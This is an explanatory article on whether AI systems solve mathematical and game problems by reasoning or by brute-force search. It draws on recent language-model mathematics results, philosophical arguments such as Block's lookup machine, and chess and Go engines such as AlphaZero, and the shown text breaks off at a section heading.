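# Do AI systems reason or brute-force? The dispute over how machines solve problems

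## What is the dispute about?

Language models are computer programs that produce text. Since about 2024 they have become able to solve hard problems in programming and mathematics, including some that specialists had failed to solve for decades, and researchers disagree on how they do it. Some think the models reason, meaning that training has given them something like a mathematician's judgement and they go fairly directly to an answer. Others think the models use brute force, trying a great many possibilities very fast until one works. Castelvecchi (2026) uses the same contrast in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* to describe how computers now contribute logically sound reasoning as well as brute-force calculation.

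People have used a result from July 2026 to support both accounts. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates in its modern form from 1939. The conjecture concerns maps made of polynomials, which move the points of a space to other points. According to the conjecture, if such a map passes a certain test for never folding or crushing the space around any point, another polynomial map can undo it. Alpöge's map passes the test but sends three different points to the same place, so no map can undo it.

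Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, thought such a map "highly unlikely to be located by brute force". For a map of this degree to pass the test, 1,329 coefficients would normally have to cancel, but its three polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, said in Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* that the difficulty instead seemed to lie in "navigating an enormous search space" of possible maps. Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University was less impressed, saying in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) that the result mostly shows there are "a lot of polynomials". In Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), Bruce Schneier and a co-author guessed that the model combined learned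 intuition with extensive computational search. None of them had watched the model at work. Van den Essen, who has worked on the problem since 1985, recalled in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) that on first seeing the map, it was not at all clear how Alpöge had obtained it.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. To produce a token, the model passes the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, which do arithmetic with the model's weights, the billions of values set during training. One run through the stack is called a forward pass, and it produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the stack again. Because of the randomness, a model can give different answers to the same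 question, which is why it makes sense to ask it a hundred times.

The stack has the same number of layers whether the next token is trivial or settles a hard question, but a model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts that in 2022 researchers found models did better on simple logic and mathematics when the prompt included worked examples, or just an instruction to think step by step. The intermediate text is called a chain of thought. Each of its tokens becomes input to the next forward pass, so a long chain gives the model more computation and somewhere to keep partial results. Whether the text is also a true record of how the model got its answer is contested.

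Starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers trained models, called reasoning models, to write these chains without being prompted to. The training is mostly reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a machine can check. The model writes several chains for one problem, a checker marks each final answer right or wrong, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the tokens in successful chains become more probable and those in failed chains less probable. This process is repeated for a very large number of problems. Nobody needs to write out the correct reasoning for the model to copy, because the training only requires a way to recognise a correct answer. This largely explains why the models have improved so steadily in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, for example by running a program. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to counterexamples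 by training language models to propose a counterexample together with a formal proof that a computer can check.

Reinforcement learning of this kind works by trying many things and keeping what works. The results are stored in the model's weights, so the finished model may solve on its first attempt a problem that took thousands of attempts in training, which is called amortisation. This complicates the dispute, because a model that goes straight to an answer today may be able to do so because of extensive earlier trial and error. A reward for correct answers also does not, by itself, teach a model to try fewer things. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) proposed also penalising a model in training for exploring too many dead ends, to see whether it would then do research in a more human way.

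The checker is a verifier, meaning anything that can test a candidate answer. For software, it may be a unit test, a small program that runs the code and compares the output with the expected result. For mathematics, the strictest verifiers are proof-checking languages such as Lean. Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that people can use these languages to express an argument precisely enough for a computer to confirm it. When Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several proof-checkers by the next day. Verifying the Jacobian map took much less, and *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), which checks it in Isabelle/HOL, a system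 similar to Lean, is dated the day of the announcement.

Verifiers can also be poor. Castelvecchi describes two problem-solvers, Liam Price and Kevin Barreto, who feed ChatGPT's proofs back to ChatGPT and have it look for errors. They make it try again until it reports that the proof looks correct. Language models used as verifiers miss many errors and flag some that aren't there. This matters because making many attempts is of little use without a reliable way to pick out the good one.

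### Search, brute force and learned inference

Search means solving a problem by generating candidate steps or answers, evaluating them and keeping those that do well. All the possible sequences of steps form a search tree, which grows exponentially with the number of steps. Pruning means discarding a branch without exploring it. Brute force is search with little guidance about which candidates to try, so success depends on how many the solver tries. Learned inference means reaching an answer through computations that training has built into the model's weights, with few or no alternatives tried.

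Reasoning can include search. In the ordinary sense, reasoning means reaching a sound conclusion through steps that follow from one another, and a mathematician who tries five approaches and abandons four has both reasoned and searched. Lee's remark and Tao's about the Jacobian map are therefore compatible. The space of candidates was enormous, and something must have guided the model through it. The remaining disagreement is about how much guidance there was and how much trial and error.

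It also matters where one looks for the search, because a modern AI system can try out options in at least four places. The least visible is the forward pass, where the layers could in principle compare several continuations before the model outputs a single token, without any of this showing in the text. A second is the chain of thought, where a model can start on one approach, find a flaw, and go back to try another. This search is at least partly visible in the text, and it can be very long. Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude used 31 million output tokens, over two sessions, to find a new lower bound in work towards the Riemann hypothesis. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, that is over 20 million words.

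Search can also take place across separate attempts. A developer can run the same model on the same problem a thousand times, or have many copies work as agents that divide up the task, and use a verifier or a vote to choose among the results. Each attempt may appear to go straight to an answer, even though the system as a whole discards nearly everything it produces. Finally, the model can write a program and run it. If the program tests ten million polynomials and reports the ones that pass, then ordinary software has done the search by brute force, though the model selected which ten million to test.

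These places are easy to confuse, partly because one request can trigger searches in several of them. Goldberg (2026), in *Mathematics and AI*, reports that a single prompt can now solve some research problems, given instructions such as "Don't give up. Check your results carefully. Keep trying. Build a Lean certificate." The user sees only one question and one answer, but the model may have tried dozens of failed approaches in between, with a proof-checker rejecting each one.

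A good part of the dispute arises because some people are talking about search by outside software and others about search within the model's chain of thought. Quanta Magazine asked Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, whether anything outside the chain of thought, perhaps Lean, had helped produce the company's May 2026 solution to the unit distance problem, an 80-year-old question in geometry. Bubeck replied that the model reasons as a human would, and that humans don't use Lean when they reason. That clearly answers the question about outside software, but it doesn't settle how many approaches the model tried and dropped within the chain of thought, which may well be what a sceptic means by "search".

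### A proof of thirty steps

A toy example shows the trade-off between guidance and trial and error. Suppose a proof takes 30 steps, with 50 possible moves at each step, only one of which is right. There are 50^30 possible sequences, or about 10^51. A computer that blindly tested a billion billion of them every second would need about 10^33 seconds to try them all, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old.

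If the solver has enough judgement to rule out 48 of the 50 moves at each step, 2^30 sequences remain, about 1.1 billion, which a computer with a fast verifier can get through. If its judgement improves until it picks the right move 90% of the time, it gets all 30 steps right in 0.9^30, or 4.2%, of its attempts, and needs about 24 attempts on average. In general, a solver that picks the right move with probability p needs an average of (1/p)^n attempts to find a proof of n steps.

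| Chance of the right move at each step | Average attempts, 30 steps | Average attempts, 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (blind choice among 50) | about 10^51 | about 10^102 |
| 50% (two plausible options) | about 1.1 billion | about 1.2 × 10^18 |
| 90% | about 24 | about 560 |
| 99% | about 1.4 | about 1.8 |

The 90% solver resembles search because it fails in 23 of 24 attempts and relies on a verifier to identify the one that succeeds. But it needs 24 attempts rather than 10^51, and that difference is due entirely to learned judgement. Learned inference and brute force are two ends of a scale, and the table shows no point where one becomes the other.

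Unlike the example, real proofs have many routes, and their steps are not equally hard. A model that never errs on 29 of the steps and has a 4.2% chance at the remaining one also needs about 24 attempts, although it is a very different kind of solver. If it has no chance at that step because it never produces the necessary idea, more attempts will not help. The example also assumes that the verifier checks only finished proofs. If something could tell the solver after every move whether it was still on the right path, even the blind solver would need at most 50 × 30 = 1,500 tests. Lean can confirm that a step is valid, but not that it brings the proof closer to completion. Mathematicians judge this with what Gowers calls a "nose" for when they are making progress, which lets them prune the tree before they have explored it.

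### Who holds what, and why forecasters care

In August 2026, before that autumn's proofs, Gowers suspected that language models do best on problems that can be solved by trying many ideas, none especially novel, until one happens to work. He also suspected that people were still better at sensing which ideas were promising, though probably not for long. Quanta Magazine describes three other views. Bubeck thinks the models reason much as people do. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks they perform "approximate retrieval" from their training text, which lies between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute accepts that chains of thought improve results, but she doubts that the text reliably reflects what happens inside the model, and she wants models to reach right answers for the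 right reasons.

These four answers address more than one question. Gowers is talking about how much the models search. Kambhampati and Bubeck disagree mainly about what the learned part consists of. Under the definition above, retrieval is also learned inference if it goes to an answer without trying alternatives. One could agree with Gowers about the amount of searching and with either Kambhampati or Bubeck about the learned part.

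The amount of searching matters to people who forecast AI. Ten times the computing power buys roughly ten times as many attempts. In the toy example, that lets the 90% solver manage proofs about 22 steps longer at the same rate of success, while the solver with two plausible options gains about three steps and the blind one less than one. Raising the chance of a right move from 90% to 99% helps far more, because 24 attempts are then enough for a proof of over 300 steps. So if recent successes rest mostly on the number of attempts, harder problems should soon require far more computing power, and Gowers raises the possibility that a combinatorial explosion is coming but is not yet apparent. If the improvement has come from better judgement, the explosion may not appear for a long time.

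The dispute also affects which kinds of work we should expect AI to master. Search needs a verifier, and much paid work has none as strict as Lean. Even so, a method that works only where answers can be checked could be widely useful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes at length Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind that proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", and he considers the improvement of AI itself testable. He says that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved until 2035.

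## What would tell reasoning from brute force?

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described an imaginary machine to show that a system's answers alone are not enough to judge how it solves problems. The machine takes the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. Its programmers have listed every conversation that people could type in an hour and kept those in which one party's replies always make sense. The list is very long but finite. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

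The machine would reply sensibly to anything, yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had done all the thinking. He compared it to a man, Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's brilliant moves are no evidence of his own skill. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, instead traces the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour. For the dispute about AI, the weaker point that very different processes can give the same answers is enough. For example, a model that had memorised every solution in a test would get full marks by lookup.

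Block knew that nobody could build the machine. He started from an estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposed that 10^15 of them make sense. At 100 sentences an hour, that gives 10^1500 possible hour-long conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He replied that his argument only required the machine to be logically possible. This is a fair defence against someone who defines intelligence as good conversation, but it doesn't help much in judging machines that exist.

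### What size and speed rule out

Computer scientists distinguish computing needs that grow polynomially, for instance with the square of a problem's length, from those that grow exponentially, multiplying with every added step. Block's list grows exponentially, since each extra sentence makes it 10^15 times longer. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes how several critics used this growth against the philosopher John Searle, who had argued that a program could pass the Turing test without understanding anything. The critics granted that a giant lookup table would understand nothing, but they thought this was irrelevant because no such table could fit in the observed universe. If a compact, efficient program passed the test, they thought, we could explain its success only by supposing that it contained representations of abstract concepts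 and some capacity for learning and reasoning.

Aaronson found this reply very interesting but was reluctant to endorse it, because it would make a system's sentience depend on how the resources it needs grow. Sentience aside, the argument can still serve as evidence about how a system produces its answers. A language model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up two terabytes, so it can't contain anything like Block's list. When it gives a sensible answer to a question nobody has asked before, it must be doing something other than looking up that exact exchange.

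This doesn't rule out forms of retrieval that need less memory, such as finding a similar case and adapting it. Block suggested that a smaller set of stored conversations plus a bag of tricks might do as well as most people, who get bored and stop paying attention. A small program can also use brute force, because trying every possibility can take only a few lines of code. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) points out that a lookup table uses memory to minimize computation. Brute force instead uses more time to save memory. So a solver's small size is evidence against lookup, and its speed is evidence against brute force. A solver that is both small and fast on long problems probably encodes some information about how the problems work.

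Aaronson gives an example of what a program without such knowledge does. A person asked whether 1,001 pigeons can fit into 1,000 holes, with at most one pigeon in each, sees immediately that they can't. One can also write the question as a logical formula and give it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make such a formula true. The standard solvers of 2011 would try one placement after another for an exponential number of steps, missing the simple reason they all fail.

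### Search made efficient by knowledge

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, thought that intelligent problem-solving was a kind of search. Their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (Newell and Simon, 1976) sets out the heuristic search hypothesis, which holds that a system solves a problem by generating candidate solutions and modifying them until one passes a test. Its intelligence lies in choosing what to try next, so that it finds a solution early. This is possible only if the problem has some pattern that the system can detect and use. If the solutions were scattered at random among the candidates, no solver could do better than another except by luck.

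Newell and Simon's simplest example is the equation AX + B = CX + D. A poor solver would try one number after another for X. A better one subtracts CX from both sides, then B, and divides by A − C. It also generates expressions and checks whether they have the form of a solution, but each expression leads to only one next expression. If every step offers b options and the solution is d steps away, the search tree has about b^d branches, and here b is 1. Chess programs of the time sometimes grew trees of a million branches, while Newell and Simon reported that grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. They concluded that the amount of search does not measure intelligence, and that what makes something a problem is that it would take a lot of search if the solver knew less.

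On this account, reasoning and brute force differ in degree, as in the 30-step example. When knowledge has brought b close to 1, what remains is learned inference. Newell and Simon thought that much of this knowledge was recognition, and estimated that a chess master has stored around 50,000 patterns. It is therefore hard to treat retrieval as the opposite of expertise, since human experts rely heavily on recognising familiar patterns, although they also have to work out what follows from them.

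A solver can also search for a better way to describe a problem, which is harder to see than a search among possible solutions. In one puzzle, two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, and the solver must decide whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. It could try every arrangement, or it could notice that the missing corners have the same colour. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes can't cover a board that has two more of one than of the other. A solver that notices this tries no arrangements. But Newell and Simon suspected that it had only exchanged a search among arrangements for a search among ways of describing the problem, and if so, counting only arrangements would miss that second search.

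Block objected to definitions that require an intelligent system to prevent the exponential growth of search. If the system need only postpone that growth until the task is over, a version of the lookup machine might qualify. If it must avoid the growth altogether, people may not qualify, because human thinking may also only postpone it. This is a serious problem for a definition of intelligence, but it matters less for comparing solvers, because we can measure how long a problem each one can handle before it needs an unmanageable amount of computation.

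### Practice, and the names of things

Newell and Simon's account concerns the work done while solving a problem, whereas François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) is more concerned with the work done beforehand. It defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account its priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience, and how far the tasks differ from what it has met before. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice on tasks they could not anticipate, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise it as much as they like with enough training data or built-in knowledge.

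These two ways of counting can disagree about amortisation. A model that succeeds at once after practising on a million similar problems is using learned inference, but Chollet would not count its success as strong evidence of intelligence. In his scheme, the intelligent system is the one that does the learning, and a network trained to play a particular game is only a frozen "skill program". Chollet did not present this as the only valid definition, and *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. His definition does suggest a useful test, which is to change a problem until earlier practice no longer helps. Chollet designed the ARC puzzles for this purpose.

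People fail such tests too. They are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a page. Chollet reports that when researchers asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. He attributes the skill at finding short routes to perceptual abilities that evolved for navigation. So a model's failure on an altered puzzle is good evidence that its skill is narrow, but weaker evidence that it wasn't reasoning on the original.

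People can also prejudge the question through the names they choose. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned of "wishful mnemonics", in a passage that Melanie Mitchell (2021) quotes in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. A programmer who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what needs proving. McDermott advised calling it G0034 and then seeing whether anyone could be persuaded that G0034 carries out some part of understanding. Mitchell extends the warning to benchmarks, which researchers often name after the abilities they hope to test, and Quanta Magazine extends it to "reasoning models" and "thinking tokens". Following McDermott's advice, one could describe a reasoning model as a language model that has had extra training and writes a lot of text before it answers. The sceptics' terms need the same scrutiny, because calling a process "brute force" or "mere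 retrieval" also makes a claim about how it works.

### Are computer discoveries brute force?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* (2024), the philosophers Walter Dean and Alberto Naibo argue that computers have succeeded on open mathematical questions through brute-force search, which they identify by four features. The program enumerates candidates and tests them. It ends with a concrete object, such as an example or a derivation. It goes through more steps than a person could survey. Its method is general and does not draw on the content of the problem. They examine three cases.

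In 1996 a program called EQP proved that every Robbins algebra is Boolean, a question about the laws of logic that had been open since the 1930s. The proof had 13 lines, but the successful run took eight days and more than 2.6 million attempts to rewrite expressions. In 2016 researchers used a SAT solver to study whether the whole numbers can be coloured with two colours so that no Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5 (3² + 4² = 5²), is all one colour. They found that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. The proof took up over 200 terabytes.

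The third case, FunSearch, used a language model to look for large cap sets, which are sets of grid points with no three evenly spaced points in a line. The model wrote short programs for building such sets, other software scored the results, and the best programs went back to the model as examples to improve on. After about 2.5 million rounds, FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, beating the previous record of 496.

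The label fits FunSearch less well than the other two. Checking every possible set would have taken more than 10^1975 tests, so nearly all of the candidates must have been ruled out without being tested. The developers ruled out many of them by choosing to search among short programs instead of sets. The language model seems to have helped too. Dean and Naibo report that for a related result the developers could not find the same sets with a SAT solver, with random changes to programs, or with a different language model. They still resist saying that the model understood something about cap sets, because it had trained on computer code in general. They may be right, but general knowledge of which programs are worth writing still guides the search. Aaronson makes a related point about evolution. The number of tornadoes needed to assemble an aeroplane from a junkyard grows exponentially with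 the number of parts, but simulated evolution keeps partial successes and builds on them, and the number of steps it needs to find good solutions can grow only polynomially. FunSearch also builds on partial successes. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) calls older computer proofs, including the Robbins one, "more or less, brute-force searches by deterministic programs", but assigns them to an era before language models.

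Dean and Naibo add that brute force is not how mathematicians have historically settled long-standing questions. But mathematicians search too. In 1945 Jacques Hadamard described invention as making many combinations of ideas, largely unconsciously, and then selecting a few. George Pólya taught students to guess, test the guess and vary the problem. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) offers two explanations for how people find long proofs even though the time needed grows roughly as b^d. One is that we see only the proofs that were easy enough to find, and the other is that there are clever ways to prove the statements that come up in practice. However, a solver that prunes its options may discard a short proof and have to find a longer one. Generating and discarding candidates is not in itself a mark of brute force, since people do it too.

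Dean and Naibo also argued that brute force can decide only statements of low logical complexity. One example is enough to prove that a number with some property exists, but no quantity of examples can prove that every number has the property. Their three cases are of the first kind or can be restated that way, and the Jacobian counterexample is also of the first kind. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement of the second kind. Dean and Naibo expected the influence of AI on mathematics to remain "evolutionary rather than revolutionary", which the proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes hard to maintain. But the proof does not by itself show that the model reasoned. A theorem's logical form limits what a search for examples can prove, but not what a search for proofs can. Even a proof about every number is a finite text, and a program can in principle search for it, as Dean and Naibo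 note.

### Five things to measure

The simplest approach is to read a model's solutions and count how often it tries every case. *Creativity or Brute Force?* (2025) did this with brainteasers. On the mathematical ones, OpenAI's o3 used brute force least. Google's Gemini Flash used it much more often than DeepSeek R1 but solved far more of the puzzles, so a brute-force style doesn't imply a weak solver. Five other measurements depend less on assuming that a model's written solution shows how it reached the answer.

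One test is how success grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1% with ten attempts, 9.5% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. A solver that succeeds on 90% of first attempts gains little from more attempts. These figures don't count any search within a chain of thought.

Changing a problem helps to separate general methods from retrieval. A solver that has learned a method should cope with new names and numbers, but one that relies on having seen something similar may not. Brute force doesn't depend on familiarity, but it fails when the problem gets bigger. Researchers can also look inside a model for intermediate results and change them to see whether the answer changes. This comes closest to what Block asked for, though it is difficult in large models.

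Another test is to remove the verifier. A program that generates 1,000 candidates, one of them correct, has a 0.1% chance of picking it at random. The test is less conclusive for reasoning models, which can check their own work even without Lean.

Finally, one can measure how the cost per solved problem, including failed attempts, grows as the solutions get longer. This growth is more revealing than the cost of any single problem, which also depends on the price of computing. The measure leaves out the cost of training, so it misses any search that took place during training.

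The table divides learned inference into general methods and retrieval, since the predictions for them differ.

| Measurement | Brute force | Guided search | Learned inference: general method | Learned inference: retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of success with attempts | Almost none at first, then in proportion to attempts | Large gains over tens or thousands of attempts | High at the first attempt, small gains after | High at the first attempt on familiar problems, small gains after |
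| Transfer to altered problems | Unaffected by new wording, fails on larger problems | Weaker where the guidance no longer fits, more attempts partly compensate | Good, including on somewhat larger problems | Falls as problems depart from the training text |
| Internal structure | Generating and testing, with little sign of the problem's structure | Estimates of which candidates are promising | Intermediate results on which the answer depends | Links to similar problems and their answers |
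| Success without a verifier | Close to chance | Much lower | Nearly unchanged | Nearly unchanged on familiar problems |
| Cost per solved problem as solutions get longer | Grows exponentially | Grows exponentially, but more slowly | Grows roughly in proportion to length | Stays low on familiar problems, with few successes elsewhere |

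## How did the same question play out in chess and Go?

In board games, researchers can switch off a program's search and measure how well it plays on judgement alone. They express playing strength as an Elo rating, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 75%, and one rated 400 points above about 91%. Each tournament or website has its own scale, so a rating means little outside the group of players that produced it.

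### Deep Blue and the tree of moves

A chess position has roughly 30 legal moves on average, so there are about 30^10, or 590 trillion, possible sequences of ten moves, counting each player's moves separately. No program can follow every sequence to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and scores the positions it reaches with an evaluation function, a formula based on features such as the pieces left and the safety of the kings. It then works backwards from these scores using a procedure called minimax. On its own turns it picks the move with the highest score, and on the opponent's turns it assumes the move with the lowest, because a good opponent will choose what is worst for the program.

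A refinement called alpha-beta pruning skips branches that cannot change the result. Suppose the program has found that one move keeps the game level. It then examines a second move and finds a reply that would cost it its queen. It can reject the second move without examining the other replies, because this one already makes the move worse than the first. If the program always examined the best moves first, it would need to score only about 2 × 30^5 positions, or 49 million, instead of all 590 trillion, to reach the same answer. Programs therefore put a lot of effort into ordering moves well, for example by running a shallow search to order the moves for a deeper one.

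IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran this kind of search on 480 special chips and examined about 200 million positions a second. At that speed, 590 trillion positions would take 34 days, while 49 million take a quarter of a second, so Deep Blue depended on ignoring most of the tree. Its designers also built knowledge from chess books into the evaluation function. Its search was therefore guided, though many people regard it as the classic case of brute force. The guidance was fairly crude, and the number of candidates was enormous.

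### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, replaces the handwritten formula with a neural network. The network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move, which indicates how promising the move is, and a value, which estimates the result of the game (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

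These outputs guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which adds positions to the tree one at a time. Each simulation starts from the current position and works down the tree, always taking the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions already examined after that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The search tries high-probability moves early, but a move's bonus shrinks with each trial, and if the results are poor, Q also drops and the search switches to other moves. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the program updates the averages along the path. In a match, AlphaZero plays the move it has tried most often.

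*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported that AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish, then the reigning computer champion. (The 2017 preprint gives 80,000 and 70 million.) AlphaZero won 155 of their 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It still won the match when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time and examined about one ten-thousandth as many positions. However, these figures overstate the saving in computation, because AlphaZero evaluated positions with a large neural network, which takes far more arithmetic than Stockfish's handwritten formula, and it had four chips designed for such work.

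The match also did not settle which approach is stronger. Stockfish's developers have since added a small, fast neural network to its evaluation. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's design. The leading program therefore combines very fast search with learned evaluation.

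In some positions, an engine with better judgement still has an advantage over one that searches more. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which Leela, in a losing position, built a fortress, an arrangement of pieces that the opponent can't break through. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still evaluated the position at +7, when +3 already corresponds to a better than 99% chance of winning. Its evaluation stayed above +3 for over 100 moves, and the game was a draw. Searching further helps little if the search still can't look far enough ahead to show that an attack is hopeless.

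### How search trains the network

AlphaZero's judgement itself came from search. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes the training method, which was first used in AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. The network starts with random weights, and the program plays against itself. Before every move, the program runs a search guided by the current network and turns the number of times the search tried each move into new probabilities. These usually favour much stronger moves than the network's own probabilities do, because the search has examined some of the consequences. The program uses the new probabilities to pick a move and plays on until the rules determine a winner.

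Training then adjusts the weights to bring the network's outputs closer to what the search and the game showed. For each position, it reduces the quantity

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result and v the network's prediction of it, π is the set of probabilities from the search and p the network's own, and the last term keeps the weights θ from growing too large. The next games use the improved network, so the same number of simulations produces a better search, which in turn provides better targets for training.

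Suppose the network gives a sacrifice a probability of 5%, but the search uses 600 of its 800 simulations on it. The training target for that move is then 75%. Training on many such examples amortises the search, because the network learns to give similar sacrifices a high probability immediately. The search can then use its simulations on what happens afterwards. AlphaZero's chess training used 800 simulations a move over 44 million games, or about 1.8 trillion simulations if a game averages 50 moves. The finished network can draw on their results in a single forward pass.

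The Go ratings give an idea of how much AlphaGo Zero's network learned from search during training. AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015, was rated 3,144 with search on 176 graphics processors. AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 3,055 without search. Adding search raised AlphaGo Zero's rating to 5,185, so search still helped a great deal even after this much training. The network was also slow to learn about ladders, forced sequences that can run across the whole board. Human beginners learn them early, perhaps because a person can follow a ladder one step at a time.

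### An exchange rate between training and search

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much training it takes to replace search in the game of Hex. Two players take turns placing pieces, and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. Hex suits this study because its difficulty changes with board size, and an existing program plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9, which gives a fixed standard. Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method, saved 2,800 versions of them at different stages, and played them against each other.

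On the 9 × 9 board, ten times as much computation in training replaced about fifteen times as much during play. At that rate, a program that needed to search 225 positions a move could manage with one, the minimum, after 100 times as much training. Jones had expected that a much smaller increase in computation during play would be enough to match the extra training. As an explanation, Jones suggested that a search has to improve only the move at hand, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up. The rate compares ratios, not total amounts of computation, so which option uses less overall depends on how much the program plays, because training is done once and search is repeated at every move.

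The other measurements showed that amortisation did not escape the exponential growth of search trees in Hex. The training computation needed for perfect play rose sevenfold with each step in board size, or about 118,000-fold from a 3 × 3 board to a 9 × 9 one. All of these programs also searched 64 positions a move, so the figure describes training and search together. Playing strength rose smoothly, by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training, without the jumps that might have marked a key insight.

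Jones also found that a program with twice its opponent's training computation won about two-thirds of the time. The odds are the same in a game where two players draw random numbers, one draws twice as many as the other, and the highest number wins. Jones thought the match might be a coincidence, so it doesn't establish that training merely collects strategies and that whoever has more of them is likelier to have the best one. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that later researchers found a similar relation between computation and strength in Connect Four and Pentago, but that doesn't tell us whether training can be traded for search at the same rate in those games.

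### Chess with the search switched off

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play chess by copying the results of another program's search. They took 10 million human games and had the chess engine Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion scored moves and would have taken a single computer 8,864 days. They then trained a 270-million-weight transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict the scores. To play, the program uses the network to score every legal move once and picks the best, without examining any replies.

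In blitz (fast) games on the website Lichess, the program reached a rating of 2,895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions while programs play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely. The program also used a little search. In overwhelmingly won positions, the network gave several moves almost the same score, so the program could switch between plans without finishing the game. To avoid this, it used Stockfish when the top five moves all scored above 99%.

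Lookup can't explain these results. The transformer solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, though only 1.33% of their starting positions were in its training data. The table compares the transformer with other programs in the same tournament. For AlphaZero and Leela, "without search" means the program's network scored the position after each legal move, and "with search" means 400 simulations. The last row compares the transformer with the version of Stockfish that supplied its training scores.

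| Program | Elo without search | Elo with search | Puzzles solved without search | Puzzles solved with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 | 82.0% | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 | 95.9% | 99.6% |
| Transformer / Stockfish | 2,299 | 2,711 | 95.4% | 99.8% |

In each row, the version with search is more than 400 points stronger, enough to score over 90% against the version without. The "without search" figures still include one step of trying alternatives. When AlphaZero and Leela played the move their networks rated most probable, their ratings fell to 1,777 and 2,292. So a single pass through a network can provide most of what a strong player needs, but 400 simulations still make a large difference.

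The number of layers mattered too. Ruoss and colleagues compared smaller networks with the same number of weights but different numbers of layers. Those with 2 and 4 layers solved 55% and 41% of the puzzles, while those with 8, 16 and 32 all solved about 80%. If the networks had only been matching stored patterns, the number of successive layers might not have mattered so much.

### Look-ahead inside the network

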